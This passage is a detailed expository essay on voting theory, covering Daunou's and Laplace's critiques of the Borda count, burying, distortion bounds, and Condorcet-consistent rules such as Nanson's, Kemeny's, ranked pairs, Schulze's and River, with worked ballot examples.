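Daunou attacked the equal gaps more directly than Condorcet had. He wrote that if an elector can use only the numbers 3, 2 and 1, they indicate the order of the candidates but don't measure how much the elector prefers one to another. He was astonished that anyone had confused the two. His reason, in the passage that *La pensée politique francophone* reproduces, is that a new candidate can change the difference between two others' ranks but not an elector's esteem for them. De Grazia's list of defects later included a similar point.

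This is a stronger objection than the complaint that Borda lacked evidence for equal gaps, because it shows that the assumption can contradict itself when the list of candidates changes. But it does not apply to the other reading of Borda's points, in which they count rivals instead of measuring esteem. Barnett thinks that Daunou misunderstood Borda's account of paired elections, which may be why Daunou did not address that reading. Pairwise majorities, which Daunou preferred, do not measure esteem either, because they ignore strength of preference.

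His complaint about the influence of other candidates applies to both readings. He wrote that the result between two candidates under Borda's method varies with the number of their competitors and with the places those competitors occupy before, after or between them, whereas an elector's preference between the two is a "simple, constant, determined comparison". Condorcet's 81 ballots can illustrate the effect of places. Suppose the ten BCA voters come to think less of C and vote BAC instead. No voter has changed their mind about A and B, and A still beats B by 41 to 40. But A's Borda score rises from 101 to 111 while B's stays at 109, so A now wins.

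### Dangerous rivals in last place

Daunou's other complaint came from watching the Institute vote. He thought it fair for electors to help their favourite by putting him first, but they had also been deliberately moving his most dangerous competitors to the bottom of their lists. This tactic is now called burying. The same lecture slides illustrate it with 21 voters. If 13 vote ABC and eight vote BAC, A wins by 34 points to 29. If the eight supporters of B instead vote BCA, though their opinion of C has not changed, A drops to 26 and B wins with 29. These are the same ballots as in the earlier example where the Condorcet winner lost, and they don't show whether the eight voters sincerely consider A the worst candidate.

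Equal gaps add to the temptation to rank a rival lower than one's true preference. With three candidates scored 2, 1 and 0, A loses one point when a voter moves A from second place to third, half the value of a first place. Under plurality, the same move would not change A's total.

Pairwise counting offers some protection against burying, or ranking a strong rival last. If the ten BCA voters among the 81 switch to BAC, A wins the Borda count by 111 points to 109. Three of the 39 voters who now rank the candidates BAC can then elect B by burying A, which lowers A's score to 108. Under Condorcet's procedure, A's majority over B stays at 41 to 40 wherever these voters rank C. To defeat A, they must make C beat A by a larger majority, which creates a cycle in which A's victory over B is the weakest majority and is dropped. That takes 31 of the 39 voters. Later researchers have studied how much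 burying matters in other elections.

Borda reportedly answered the charge that voters could manipulate his method by saying, "My scheme is intended only for honest men." Barnett takes the remark from a 1919 biography by the astronomer Jean Mascart, published 120 years after Borda's death. It can't have been a reply to Daunou's report. If Borda did say it, he was stating an assumption that Condorcet also made for much of his book, that all voters give their opinions in good faith. Condorcet examined bad faith in a later part because he thought this necessary for applying the theory. Assuming honesty also doesn't resolve the 81-voter example, in which B wins on sincere ballots.

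### Daunou's own rule

*Daunou's Voting Rule and the Lexicographic Assignment of Priorities* (Barberà, Bossert and Suzumura, 2021) describes the rule that Daunou proposed in place of Borda's. This rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. Otherwise, it removes any Condorcet losers and holds a plurality vote among the remaining candidates. Barberà and colleagues give an axiomatic characterisation, a set of conditions that only this rule satisfies. They interpret the rule as ranking several ideas of majority rule by priority, so that a lower one matters only where the higher ones leave the choice open.

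On Condorcet's 81 ballots, Daunou's rule elects A. It also corrects the fault in plurality that Borda started from. In the fifteen-voter election, D is the Condorcet loser but would win under plurality, with seven first places. Daunou's rule removes D, which leaves A with six first places, B with five and C with four, so A wins. The rule never gives points for second or third place, so its only assumption about the gaps between ranks is plurality's, which treats all places below first as equal.

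The rule gives a less convincing answer to Condorcet's 60-voter cycle. There is no Condorcet winner to elect and no Condorcet loser to remove, so A wins with 23 first places, although C beats A by 35 to 25. If B withdrew, C would be elected, so the choice between A and C depends on whether B is a candidate. Daunou had objected to the same dependence in Borda's method.

Any other rule would have the same problem with those ballots. In a three-candidate cycle, a majority prefers one of the losing candidates to the winner, so if the third candidate withdraws, a majority vote between the remaining two reverses the result. Even a rule that ignores points therefore can't always meet Daunou's demand for a constant comparison in a cycle. His criticism of the Borda count is strongest in cases like that of the 81 voters, where there is a Condorcet winner but Borda's method elects someone else.

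After the report, the Institute kept Borda's method for some kinds of election and used different methods for others, which was consistent with Daunou's advice that the rule should depend on the kind of election.

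## Deriving the gaps from assumptions about merit, from Laplace to 2026

Daunou was right that a ranking doesn't measure how highly an elector thinks of each candidate, but it does contain some evidence of this, which probability theory can turn into an estimate. The mathematician and astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace (1749–1827) explained how in 1795, six years before Daunou presented his report. He did so while lecturing at the École normale, a short-lived college for teachers in Paris, and the text survives in his *Leçons de mathématiques données à l'École Normale en 1795*.

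Borda had reasoned that B counts as halfway between A and C because nobody can say which of the two B is nearer to. Laplace instead derived equal gaps from an explicit assumption about how likely each degree of merit is. Other assumptions lead to unequal gaps, and Laplace worked out one such case.

### Laplace's urn

Laplace imagined giving each elector an urn with an unlimited supply of balls. The elector takes out a number of balls for each candidate, proportional to that candidate's merit, and writes the number beside the name. The assembly prefers the candidate with the largest sum over all ballots. A real ballot shows only that the elector would have given the first candidate more balls than the second, the second more than the third, and so on. Laplace treated all sets of numbers that fit this order as equally possible, and gave each place its average over all of them. With n candidates,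 the averages are in the proportion n, n − 1, …, 1. Subtracting one from each of these terms gives Borda's points.

Laplace repeated the argument with integrals in *The Analytic Theory of Probabilities* (third edition, 1820). He let a candidate's merit lie anywhere from zero to a maximum, a, which is the same for every elector. Among n candidates, the average merit of the k-th lowest is then ka/(n + 1). For three candidates the averages are ¼, ½ and ¾ of a, and for four they are ⅕, ⅖, ⅗ and ⅘ of a.

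*Optimal social choice functions* (Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2015) gives a short proof that needs no integrals. Suppose n + 1 points are placed at random on a circle with a circumference of 1. By symmetry, the arcs between neighbouring points all have the same average length, 1/(n + 1). Cutting the circle at one of the points and straightening it gives a line from 0 to 1. The other n points are then n independent merits, each equally likely to fall anywhere on the line, and the arcs are the gaps between them.

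Laplace's assumption has two parts, each of which serves the same purpose as a step in Borda's argument. The first is that merits are spread evenly over the range, which makes the gaps within a ballot equal. The second is that all electors share the same maximum, which makes the gaps on one ballot equal to those on another.

The calculation also answers the objection that a new candidate can change the relative gaps between the others. On Laplace's assumption, the ballot ABC implies an average gap of a/4 between A and B. If a fourth candidate, D, enters and the elector votes ADBC, the estimate rises to 2a/5. If the elector ranks D in any of the other three positions, it falls to a/5. The average over the four positions is still a/4, so the estimates are consistent. The elector's esteem for A and B stays constant, as Daunou insisted, while the evidence about it improves. This holds only if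 D's merit is drawn independently, which would not be the case if D stood because they resemble B.

On Condorcet's 81 ballots, Laplace's averages give B a total merit of 47½ and A a total of 45½, if the maximum merit on each ballot is 1. These are estimates, and the true totals could be in the opposite order. If the merits are independent and evenly spread, the probability that B's true total is higher is about 87%.

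Laplace called this "the mode of election that the theory of probabilities indicates", but he didn't recommend it. In the lecture, he warned that electors are often moved by passions and private interests, and put the rival they most fear in last place, which gives a great advantage to mediocre candidates. He judged the method inferior in practice to the ones in common use. In the treatise, he added that even the most honest electors do this, and that the institutions that had adopted the method had given it up.

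Burying also undermines the derivation, since the average merit of a place depends on whom the electors put there. Suppose there are three candidates and half of the electors, chosen at random, swap their true second and third choices. Second and last place then both have an average merit of ⅜, halfway between ½ and ¼. The scale that fits these ballots is plurality's, which has no gap between second and third.

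### A different scale for judges

Laplace did not think that equal gaps suited every vote. In both texts he considered a tribunal whose members rank several possible causes of an event, or several propositions of which only one can be true. A candidate's merit takes nothing away from a rival's, but here a judge who finds one cause more probable must find the others less so, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. Laplace again treated every division that fits the ranking as equally possible. With n causes, the average probability of the one in place r, counting from the top, is

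(1/n) × (1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/n).

For three causes this gives 11/18, 5/18 and 2/18. The gap between first and second is twice the gap between second and third, so on a scale from 0 to 1, second place is worth ⅓.

The difference can change the result. In the earlier profile, 13 voters rank ABC and eight rank BCA. If A, B and C are candidates for office, Borda's points elect B by 29 to 26. If they are three explanations of a crime, the average probabilities add up to 159/18 for A and 153/18 for B, so the tribunal should settle on A. The two cases use the same ballots and Laplace's same method, but different assumptions about the numbers behind the rankings.

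### The scale that maximises expected welfare

Modern economists usually refer to utility instead of merit, and ask which voting rule gives voters the highest total utility on average. In *On the Justice of Decision Rules*, Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer (2011) prove that this rule is always a positional scoring rule if all utilities are independent draws from one distribution. Their proof generalizes Laplace's reasoning.

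1. If a voter puts a candidate in a certain place, the voter's expected utility from that candidate is the average utility of whatever occupies that place.
2. Because the draws are independent, nobody else's ballot adds any information about this voter's utilities.
3. A candidate's expected total is therefore the sum of these averages over all ballots.
4. Giving each place its average utility as points, and electing the candidate with the most, maximises the expected total.

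No rule that uses only the rankings can do better, whether or not it uses points. Boutilier and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a weaker assumption. They assume that voters are independent of each other and that no candidate is favoured in advance, but they allow a single voter's utilities for different candidates to be linked. Their result therefore covers Laplace's judges, whose probabilities must add up to 1.

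Whether the gaps should be equal depends on the distribution. The table compares three.

| Distribution of utilities | Candidates | Expected gaps, from the bottom up | Points from last place to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even, from 0 to 1 | 4 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 |
| Exponential, with mean 1 | 4 | 0.33, 0.50, 1 | 0, 0.18, 0.45, 1 |
| Normal, with standard deviation 1 | 5 | 0.67, 0.50, 0.50, 0.67 | 0, 0.29, 0.50, 0.71, 1 |

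An exponential distribution describes a field in which most candidates are poor and a few are outstanding. Among candidates who exceed a given level, the amount by which they exceed it has the same distribution as the original utilities, and this property determines the gaps. With a mean of 1, the lowest of four draws averages ¼. The amounts by which the other three exceed it follow the same exponential distribution, so the next one up averages ⅓ more, the next ½ more, and the highest 1 more. These gaps are in the same proportion as those between the places on a judge's ranking of four causes, because dividing four exponential draws by their sum makes every division of the total equally likely.

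A normal distribution, or bell curve, puts most candidates near the middle, so the gaps between neighbours are smaller there and larger at the top and bottom. The resulting scale is close to Borda's, and with three candidates it is the same. Any distribution that is symmetrical about its centre puts the middle one of three candidates halfway between the other two on average, so for three candidates Laplace needed to assume only symmetry, not an even spread. With four or more candidates, symmetry alone doesn't guarantee equal gaps.

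Apesteguia and colleagues describe how the gaps should depend on the distribution of utilities. If high utilities are more common than low ones, the top candidates are close together and the larger gaps should be at the bottom, as in antiplurality. If low utilities are more common, the larger gaps should be at the top, as in plurality. If voters find most candidates either very good or very bad, the largest gaps should be in the middle, between the good candidates and the bad ones.

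Assuming an even spread isn't neutral, because the resulting gaps depend on the scale of measurement, as they did in the earlier example of the square fields. If a field's area is equally likely to be anything from zero up to some maximum, the expected areas of three fields are equally spaced, but their expected side lengths are not. The gap in expected side length between the smallest and middle fields is a third larger than the gap between the middle and largest.

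Equal gaps also depend on the aim of maximizing total utility. Apesteguia and colleagues derive approximate scales for two other aims. One is to elect the candidate whose least satisfied voter is as well off as possible. With three candidates and evenly spread utilities, their formula makes second place worth ¾. The other aim is to make the most satisfied voter as happy as possible, which few people would defend as just. Second place is then worth ¼, as it is on Nauru's scale. On the fourteen ballots used at the start, C wins at ¾, B wins at ½, and A and B tie at ¼.

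The case for Borda is strong when utilities are evenly spread and the aim is the highest total utility. Weber (1978), in *Comparison of Public Choice Systems*, found that the Borda count represents voters' preferences markedly better than plurality does, and essentially as well as any system can when there are many candidates. According to Apesteguia and colleagues, he proved that it becomes the best positional scoring rule as elections grow large. Boutilier and colleagues strengthened the result by proving that, when utilities are evenly spread, the Borda count has the highest expected total utility of any rule based on rankings, in elections of any size.

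### What large electorates repair

Errors about individual voters cancel out over many ballots only if they aren't all in the same direction, and Laplace's assumption makes it possible to calculate how much a shared error matters. If each of the 13 ABC and eight BCA voters in the earlier example values their favourite at 1 and their last choice at 0, A's total is 13, and B's is 8 plus whatever B is worth to the 13 voters who rank B second. The Borda count in effect assumes that B is worth 6½ to those 13 voters together, which makes B the better choice by 14½ to 13. If B is actually worth less than 5 to them, A has the higher total and the Borda count elects the wrong candidate.

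If B's value to each of the 13 is an independent draw, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, this happens about 7.5% of the time. With a hundred times as many voters, 1,300 ABC and 800 BCA, the 1,300 values would have to add up to less than 500, when their expected sum is 650. The probability of that is practically zero. In a large electorate of independent voters, only the average value of second place matters.

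The outcome is different if the 1,300 voters agree about how good B is. In the extreme case they all place B at the same point, which may be anywhere between 0 and 1. A is then the better candidate whenever that point is below 5/13, which happens 38% of the time. The percentage is the same with 13 voters or 13 million, because everyone makes the same error and it never cancels out. Real electorates will be somewhere between these two cases.

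Differences in scale cause a similar problem. If how much voters care is unrelated to whom they support, the differences average out. But if one candidate's supporters care more than the rest, as in the earlier variation on Borda's 21 electors, that candidate can have the highest total utility and still lose, and enlarging every group of voters in proportion doesn't change the result.

The Borda count can still perform well when voters' opinions are correlated. Merrill (1984), in *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems*, simulated elections in which voters and candidates occupy positions in a political space. He varied the correlation structure, the number of dimensions and how widely the candidates were spread. The Borda count did well on both of his measures of efficiency, and plurality did badly. This is good evidence for counting lower preferences, but weaker evidence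 for equal gaps, since many other scales also give points for second place.

Boutilier and colleagues call the assumptions behind their own theorem unrealistic. They propose instead to estimate the points from sample elections in which the voters' utilities are known, by finding the scale that would have produced the highest total utility. The number of samples needed grows only slightly faster than the number of candidates. Finding the exact best scale is computationally hard, but standard optimisation software can solve their formulation of the problem in practice. In their tests on simulated utilities and one real data set, both the fitted scales and the Borda count lost very little utility compared with the best possible choices. Small departures from equal gaps may therefore matter less in practice than the theory suggests, although one real data set can't establish this for elections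 in general.

### What every scale assumes

Any fixed list of points can thus be best for one population of voters and poor for another. The economists Nitzan and Nitzan (2024) observe in *Balancing democracy* that positional scoring rules imply a restricted form of cardinal utility that can be compared between people. Their working paper of the same title names two restrictions. The utilities are an arbitrary function of the candidates' ranks alone, and all voters assign the same utility to the same rank. The first restriction covers the assumption in Borda's step 4, and the second covers the one in step 5.

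No real electorate literally satisfies either restriction, but the theorems on expected welfare show that it doesn't have to. It is enough for the points to match the average utilities of the places and for the errors to be independent. This requirement is much weaker, but it still involves finding out what the averages are.

Nitzan and Nitzan also try to weigh strength of preference against majority rule. In their example, three voters rank four options yzwx, xyzw and zywx. Two of the three prefer w to x, but x has 3 Borda points and w has 2, because the second voter puts x first and w last. Ranking w above x, as the majority does, ignores x's lead of one point out of its three, a loss of one-third. Ranking x above w, as Borda does, ignores the majority's lead of one vote out of its two, a loss of one-half. They averaged these losses over simulated elections, and majority rule had a lower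 average loss than the Borda count.

But they measure strength of preference in Borda points, and so assume equal gaps. If the points were 1, 1, 1 and 0, then w would lead x by 2 to 1, and there would be no conflict with the majority. When they compare majority rule with plurality, they measure strength of preference in plurality's points instead, and plurality does better. Because the measure changes with the rule, the comparison can't show which gaps are right.

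### The worst case

Someone who doesn't trust any assumption about averages can ask how badly a rule might do. Computer scientists measure this by distortion, an idea that Boutilier and colleagues trace to Procaccia and Rosenschein. A rule's distortion on a set of ballots is the largest possible ratio of the best candidate's total utility to the winner's, across all the utilities that could lie behind those ballots. A distortion of 1 means that the rule certainly chose the best candidate, and a distortion of 10 means that another candidate may have ten times the winner's total utility.

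The Borda count does extremely badly by this measure. Suppose three voters submit the ballots ABCD, CBDA and DBAC. B is second on every ballot and wins with 6 points, while A, C and D have 4 each. On Laplace's assumption this is a sensible choice, since B's expected total is 1.8 and the others' is 1.4. But each voter may value their first choice at 1, B at a tiny amount e, and the candidates below B at even less. A, C and D are then each worth at least 1 to the group and B is worth only 3e, so the ratio is at least 1/(3e), which grows without limit as e shrinks.

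Plurality's distortion is limited if each voter's utilities add up to 1. With m candidates and n voters, the plurality winner has at least n/m first places. A voter's favourite must be worth at least 1/m to that voter, or the utilities couldn't add up to 1. The winner's total is therefore at least n/m². No candidate's total can exceed n, so the distortion is at most m², or 16 with four candidates. According to Alipour and Goyal's *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026), no rule that always picks a definite winner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The Borda count and Copeland's rule, which elects the candidate who wins the most pairwise contests, have unlimited distortion in the same setting.

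Plurality does better here because a ranking guarantees that the first place is worth at least 1/m to the voter, while every lower place may be worth nothing. The guaranteed values of the places are thus 1/m, 0, …, 0, which is plurality's scale, whereas Laplace's average values are equally spaced. Anyone who believes that second choices are usually worth something will find the guaranteed values far too low.

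The earlier worst-case argument for Borda limited the possible error about a middle candidate's position. Distortion instead measures the ratio between two totals, which becomes very large when the winner's total is close to zero. The gaps that best guard against the worst case therefore depend on which kind of mistake one wants to avoid.

The worst case improves if a rule may choose the winner partly at random. Boutilier and colleagues prove that any such rule has a distortion of at least the order of √m on some ballots, and they construct one that stays close to this limit on all ballots. A simpler version does nearly as well by basing the candidates' chances on the points 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, the scale Nauru uses. Few electorates would accept a lottery, but the result shows that unequal gaps can also be derived from principles.

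### When rankings are partly random

The example with three ballots depends on a suspicious coincidence. The voters see almost no difference between B and the two candidates they rank below B, yet all three put B second. Alipour and Goyal assume instead that voters make random errors when they rank candidates, and that these errors matter most when two candidates seem about equally good. Each utility lies between 0 and 1. The probability that a voter ranks X above Z is

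1/(1 + e^(−βd)),

where d is the voter's utility for X minus their utility for Z, and β measures how accurately rankings reflect utilities. When d is 0, the probability is ½. When d is 1, it is 73% if β is 1 and 99.3% if β is 5.

Suppose instead that β is 5 and that a third of a large electorate values only A, a third only C and a third only D. Nobody values B. A's supporters nearly always rank A above B, while the other two-thirds of the voters are indifferent between A and B and split evenly. B therefore gets about 34% of the votes against A, and the same share against C and D. B, which won before, now finishes last under the Borda count.

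Alipour and Goyal prove that in very large elections of this kind the distortion of the Borda count is at most

β × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

however many candidates there are. This is about 2.2 when β is 1 and about 5.1 when β is 5. Plurality has no such protection. When β is 5 and there are 100 candidates, their lower bound for plurality comes to nearly 49.

The Borda count performs well here because a candidate's Borda score is the sum of their pairwise votes. If the probability of ranking X above Z rose linearly with the difference in utility, these sums would order the candidates exactly by average utility. The real curve is steepest where the difference is small and flattens where it is large. A voter who greatly prefers X can do no more than rank X above Z every time, so strong preferences count for too little compared with weak ones. The larger β is, the sooner the curve flattens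 and the weaker the guarantee becomes. As voters' errors disappear, the bound grows without limit and the earlier worst case returns.

The same curve appears in the training of AI language models. People compare pairs of outputs, and developers fit a single reward score to each output so that differences in score predict the choices. When people with different tastes contribute to one pool of comparisons, and every pair of outputs appears equally often, the best fit predicts exactly as many wins for each output as it had. Predicted wins rise with the score in the same way for every output, so outputs with more wins have higher scores. An output's total wins are its Borda score, so the fitted rewards rank outputs in Borda order, even though nobody chose the Borda count as a voting rule. Alipour and Goyal report that Gölz and colleagues proved the distortion of the Borda count can come close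 to β when β is large, so the output with the highest reward may give people only about 1/β of the satisfaction that another would. Gölz and colleagues' upper limit on the distortion was of the order of β², which Alipour and Goyal reduced to roughly β.

This defence is not specific to equal gaps, because Alipour and Goyal prove the same upper bound for Copeland's rule, which gives no points for places and ignores the size of each pairwise majority. They also note that Copeland's rule has a much better guarantee than Borda in a related model, where voters and candidates are points in a space and voters want a winner close to them.

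## Rules that elect the Condorcet winner, from 1882 to 2026

Copeland's rule always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one, because no other candidate can win as many contests. The Borda count doesn't, as Condorcet's example with 81 ballots shows, and neither does any other positional scoring rule. But Borda scores alone can rule out some candidates as the Condorcet winner. In 1882 Edward Nanson, a mathematician in Melbourne, used this fact to turn the Borda count into a rule that always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one.

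### Always above the average

With n voters and m candidates, the average Borda score is n(m − 1)/2. A Condorcet winner gets more than n/2 votes in each of m − 1 pairwise contests, so their Borda score is above this average, and a Condorcet loser's is below it.

The same proof is even shorter in terms of margins. A candidate's margin over a rival is the number of voters who prefer the candidate minus the number who prefer the rival. Goto and Nakada (2026), in *Recursive Borda Aggregation*, add up each candidate's margins to get a centred Borda score, which equals twice the ordinary score minus n(m − 1). The average centred score is zero, because every margin counts once as a plus and once as a minus. On the 81 ballots the centred scores are

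- A: 1 + 39 = 40
- B: −1 + 57 = 56
- C: −39 − 57 = −96

A Condorcet winner's margins are all positive, so their sum is positive. But another candidate can have a larger sum, which is why B beats A under the Borda count.

The result also holds for some candidates who tie a contest. Barberà and Bossert (2023) point out in *Intermediate Condorcet Winners and Losers* that if a winner need only beat or tie every rival, and a loser need only lose to or tie every rival, one candidate can be both. C is both on the fourteen ballots from the beginning, because it ties with A and with B. They propose instead to recognise a candidate who loses to nobody and beats at least one rival, as B does on those ballots. Such a candidate's margins still add up to more than zero, so its Borda score is above average. B's score is 15, and the average is 14.

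Peter Fishburn and William Gehrlein proved in 1976 that the Borda count, with its equal gaps, is the only positional scoring rule that never elects a Condorcet loser. *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules* (2026) defines one rule as dominating another if it avoids electing a Condorcet loser on every profile where the other avoids it, and on at least one profile where the other doesn't. The Borda count dominates every other scoring rule, but no other scoring rule dominates any, however close to equal its gaps are. With three candidates, even a scale that makes second place worth 0.499 does not dominate plurality.

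The Borda count is less exceptional in practice than this suggests. With three candidates, and first place worth 1 point, second 0.5 and third 0, a Condorcet loser always trails the Borda winner by at least one point. Lowering second place to 0.499 changes the difference between two candidates by at most 0.001 points per voter, so in an election with fewer than a thousand voters, the 0.499 scale never elects a Condorcet loser either.

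### Removing the low scorers

Under Nanson's rule, the counter calculates the Borda scores, removes every candidate whose score is at or below the average, and recounts the ballots as if only the remaining candidates had stood. This continues until one candidate remains or all those remaining have the same score. A Condorcet winner beats every other remaining candidate head-to-head, so their score is above the average in every round and they are never removed.

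On Condorcet's 81 ballots, A scores 101, B scores 109 and C scores 33. The average is 81, so C is eliminated. In the recount, A has 41 points and B has 40, for an average of 40½, so B is eliminated and A wins.

Joseph Baldwin described a version of Nanson's rule in 1926 that removes only the candidate with the lowest score in each round. It also never removes a Condorcet winner, whose score is always above the average. The two rules can elect different candidates when there is no Condorcet winner. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, give an example with 17 voters: four vote ACB, five BAC, three CAB and five CBA. The Borda scores are 16 for A, 15 for B and 20 for C, with an average of 17. Nanson's rule removes A and B together and elects C. Baldwin's rule removes only B, and A then beats C by 9 to 8.

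These eliminations depend on equal gaps. In Condorcet's first example with 60 voters, C beats both rivals but has the fewest first places, so a rule that eliminates candidates on that basis would remove the Condorcet winner in the first round. Goto and Nakada credit John Smith with proving in 1973 that, among elimination procedures based on points, only those using Borda's scale always keep the Condorcet winner. Someone who rejects Borda's result on the 81 ballots may therefore still want to use his scale to decide whom to eliminate.

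The city of Marquette, Michigan, adopted Nanson's rule for its elections in the 1920s but repealed it in 1933 because the counting was too complicated. The University of Melbourne used the rule until 1983.

Elimination also means that moving a candidate up a ballot can make them lose under Baldwin's rule, whereas it always helps them under the Borda count. Suppose 17 voters cast these ballots.

| Ballots | First | Second | Third |
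|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | A | C | B |
| 4 | B | A | C |
| 3 | C | B | A |
| 2 | B | C | A |

The Borda scores are 20 for A, 15 for B and 16 for C. B is eliminated, and A beats C by 12 to 5. Now suppose the two BCA voters move A above C and vote BAC. A's score rises to 22 and C's falls to 14, so C is eliminated instead of B. B then beats A by 9 to 8. A loses because its extra support eliminated the rival it could beat. Nanson's rule elects A both times here, but it can fail in the same way on other profiles.

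### How much a rule may remove

Goto and Nakada study a family of these procedures, which they call recursive Borda rules. In each round, such a rule uses only the current Borda scores to decide which candidates to remove, and it always removes at least those with the lowest score. It stops when all the remaining scores are equal. They prove that a rule in this family always elects the Condorcet winner if and only if it never removes a candidate whose score is above the average.

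One half of the proof is the argument already given for Nanson's rule. The other half shows that removing any candidate above the average could eliminate the Condorcet winner. For example, a different set of 81 ballots gives each candidate the same Borda score as the original 81 but makes B the Condorcet winner instead of A. A counter who sees only the scores can't tell the two elections apart and must keep both A and B. Goto and Nakada prove that for any candidate above the average, some set of ballots with scores in the same proportions makes that candidate the Condorcet winner.

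Baldwin's rule therefore removes as few candidates as the family allows, and Nanson's removes as many as it can without risking the removal of a Condorcet winner. A version between the two removes everyone below the average and keeps those exactly on it. All three elect the Condorcet winner when there is one, so the choice between them matters only in cycles and ties.

### Black's compromise

The Scottish economist Duncan Black proposed a simpler combination in *The Theory of Committees and Elections* (1958). Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise elects the candidate with the highest Borda score. It elects A on the 81 ballots. In Condorcet's 60-voter cycle it elects B, who has 69 points.

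Under Black's rule, unlike Baldwin's, moving up a ballot never hurts a candidate. Its weakness is that it combines two different ideas of a good winner, and a single vote can switch the count from one to the other. The economists Salvador Barberà and Walter Bossert characterised the rule axiomatically in 2025, apparently for the first time. Some of their axioms express what Borda's and Condorcet's approaches share, and others how they differ.

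### Six majorities and four candidates

Many other rules use the pairwise contests directly, without Borda scores. Brandt and colleagues report that with three candidates, minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze's rule, Split Cycle and Kemeny's rule all give the same answer, and that this answer matches the one case Condorcet described clearly, in which the smallest majority in a cycle is set aside. With four candidates, these rules can disagree. Suppose 101 voters produce these results.

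| Contest | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| B over C | 58 to 43 | 15 |
| D over A | 57 to 44 | 13 |
| A over C | 56 to 45 | 11 |
| C over D | 55 to 46 | 9 |
| A over B | 54 to 47 | 7 |
| B over D | 53 to 48 | 5 |

A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, so the majorities form a cycle and there is no Condorcet winner.

*Voting, the Symmetric Group, and Representation Theory* (Daugherty, Eustis and colleagues, 2007) uses a form of Copeland's rule that subtracts each candidate's losses from their wins. A and B tie for first with two wins and one loss each, while C and D have one win and two losses each. Ties are common under this rule because it reduces each contest to a win, a loss or a draw.

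Minimax elects the candidate whose worst defeat is by the smallest margin. A's worst defeat is by 13 votes, B's by 7, C's by 15 and D's by 9, so B wins.

In 1959 the mathematician John Kemeny proposed choosing the complete ranking of the candidates that agrees with the most pairwise preferences among the voters. The 101 voters here express six pairwise preferences each, 606 in total. The ranking ABCD agrees with 320 of them and contradicts only one majority, the one that prefers D to A. The next best ranking, DABC, agrees with 319. It contradicts the majorities that prefer B and C to D, whose margins add up to 14, one more than D's margin over A. So Kemeny's rule elects A.

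Nicolaus Tideman's ranked pairs method, published in 1987, repairs Condorcet's instructions in the way described earlier. It accepts the majorities from largest to smallest and skips any that contradict those already accepted.

1. Accept B over C, D over A, and A over C.
2. Skip C over D, because D is already above A and A above C.
3. Accept A over B.
4. Skip B over D, because D is already above A and A above B.

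The accepted majorities give the ranking DABC, so D wins.

Markus Schulze's 1997 rule compares chains of majorities. In a chain from X to Y, X beats one candidate, that candidate beats the next, and so on until the chain reaches Y. A chain's strength is its smallest margin of victory. X finishes ahead of Y if the strongest chain from X to Y is stronger than the strongest chain from Y to X.

B loses to A directly by 7. But B beats C by 15, C beats D by 9 and D beats A by 13, which makes a chain of strength 9 from B to A. No chain from A to B is stronger than 7, so B finishes ahead of A. B also finishes ahead of D, because its strongest chain to D, through C, has strength 9 and D's strongest chain to B has strength 7. B finishes ahead of C by 15 to 7 on the same measure. Schulze's rule therefore elects B.

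From the same results, Kemeny's rule elects A, ranked pairs elects D and Schulze's rule elects B. All three rules elect a Condorcet winner whenever there is one, so that requirement is no help in deciding which of them is right here.

### Which winners can answer a complaint

Split Cycle, a rule by the philosophers Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit, narrows the field by removing the smallest majority in every cycle and electing every candidate who then has no defeats. The smallest majority is B's over D in the cycle ABD, C's over D in ACD, and A's over B in ABCD. Once these are removed, nobody beats B or D, so they tie.

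Döring, Brill and Heitzig (2025), in *The River Method*, explain this as a defence against complaints. Suppose a majority objects that it prefers A to the winner, B. B's supporters can reply with the chain from B through C and D to A, in which every majority is larger than the one that objected. D's supporters can answer both of D's defeats in the same way. A's supporters have no such reply to the 13-vote majority for D, because every chain from A to D contains a margin of 9 or less. By this standard, Kemeny's winner is the hardest of the three to defend. A supporter of Kemeny's rule would answer that it counts all the voters' preferences, whereas Split Cycle looks for the smallest majority in each cycle.

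Ranked pairs, Schulze's rule and River always choose from the candidates who pass this test. Jobst Heitzig described River on a mailing list in 2004, and Döring and colleagues published its theory in 2025. River works like ranked pairs, but it also skips a majority if its loser has already lost an accepted contest. In the example, River accepts B over C and D over A, but skips A over C because C has already lost to B. It can then accept C over D, and it skips the last two majorities. B wins as the only candidate without an accepted defeat, whereas ranked pairs elects D.

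Döring and colleagues prove that, with a suitable tie-break, River's winner never changes when a candidate is added whom every voter ranks below the same existing candidate. This property is River's practical attraction. Ranked pairs, Schulze's rule and Split Cycle lack it, though they share River's protection against clones. The Borda count lacks it too. On the 13 ABC and eight BCA ballots, B wins only because C is running, even though every voter ranks C below B.

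River is also easier to compute than ranked pairs when majorities tie in size. A fair way to treat such ties is to elect everyone who would win under some order of the tied majorities. Malanowski (2024), in *Conquering the Multiverse*, shows that a computer can find all these winners efficiently for River. For ranked pairs the same task is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large example.

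### Large majorities and strong preferences

Copeland's rule is the only one of these that ignores the size of a majority. Minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze's rule, Split Cycle and River only compare the sizes of majorities, while Kemeny's rule adds the margins up, as the Borda count does. If D's margin over A grew from 13 to 15 and B's over C from 15 to 17, the six margins would stay in the same order, so the rules that only compare them would elect the same winners. But the margins overruled by the ranking ABCD would now total 15, and those overruled by DABC would still total 14, so the winner under Kemeny's rule would change from A to D.

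These rules don't measure how strongly voters feel. The 58 voters who prefer B to C may hardly care, while the 43 who prefer C may think C is far better. Condorcet took a larger majority as stronger evidence that a candidate is better, but the size of a majority is still only a count of voters.

In the example, the Borda count elects B, with 158 points against 154 for A, 151 for D and 143 for C. These scores can be calculated from the same table of margins, so Borda's critics can't object that his rule needs information about preferences that their own rules do without. They disagree with him about whether a large win over C should help B against A. Under Borda's rule it always does, whereas under the others it can matter only when there is no Condorcet winner.

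### Two districts and a missing voter

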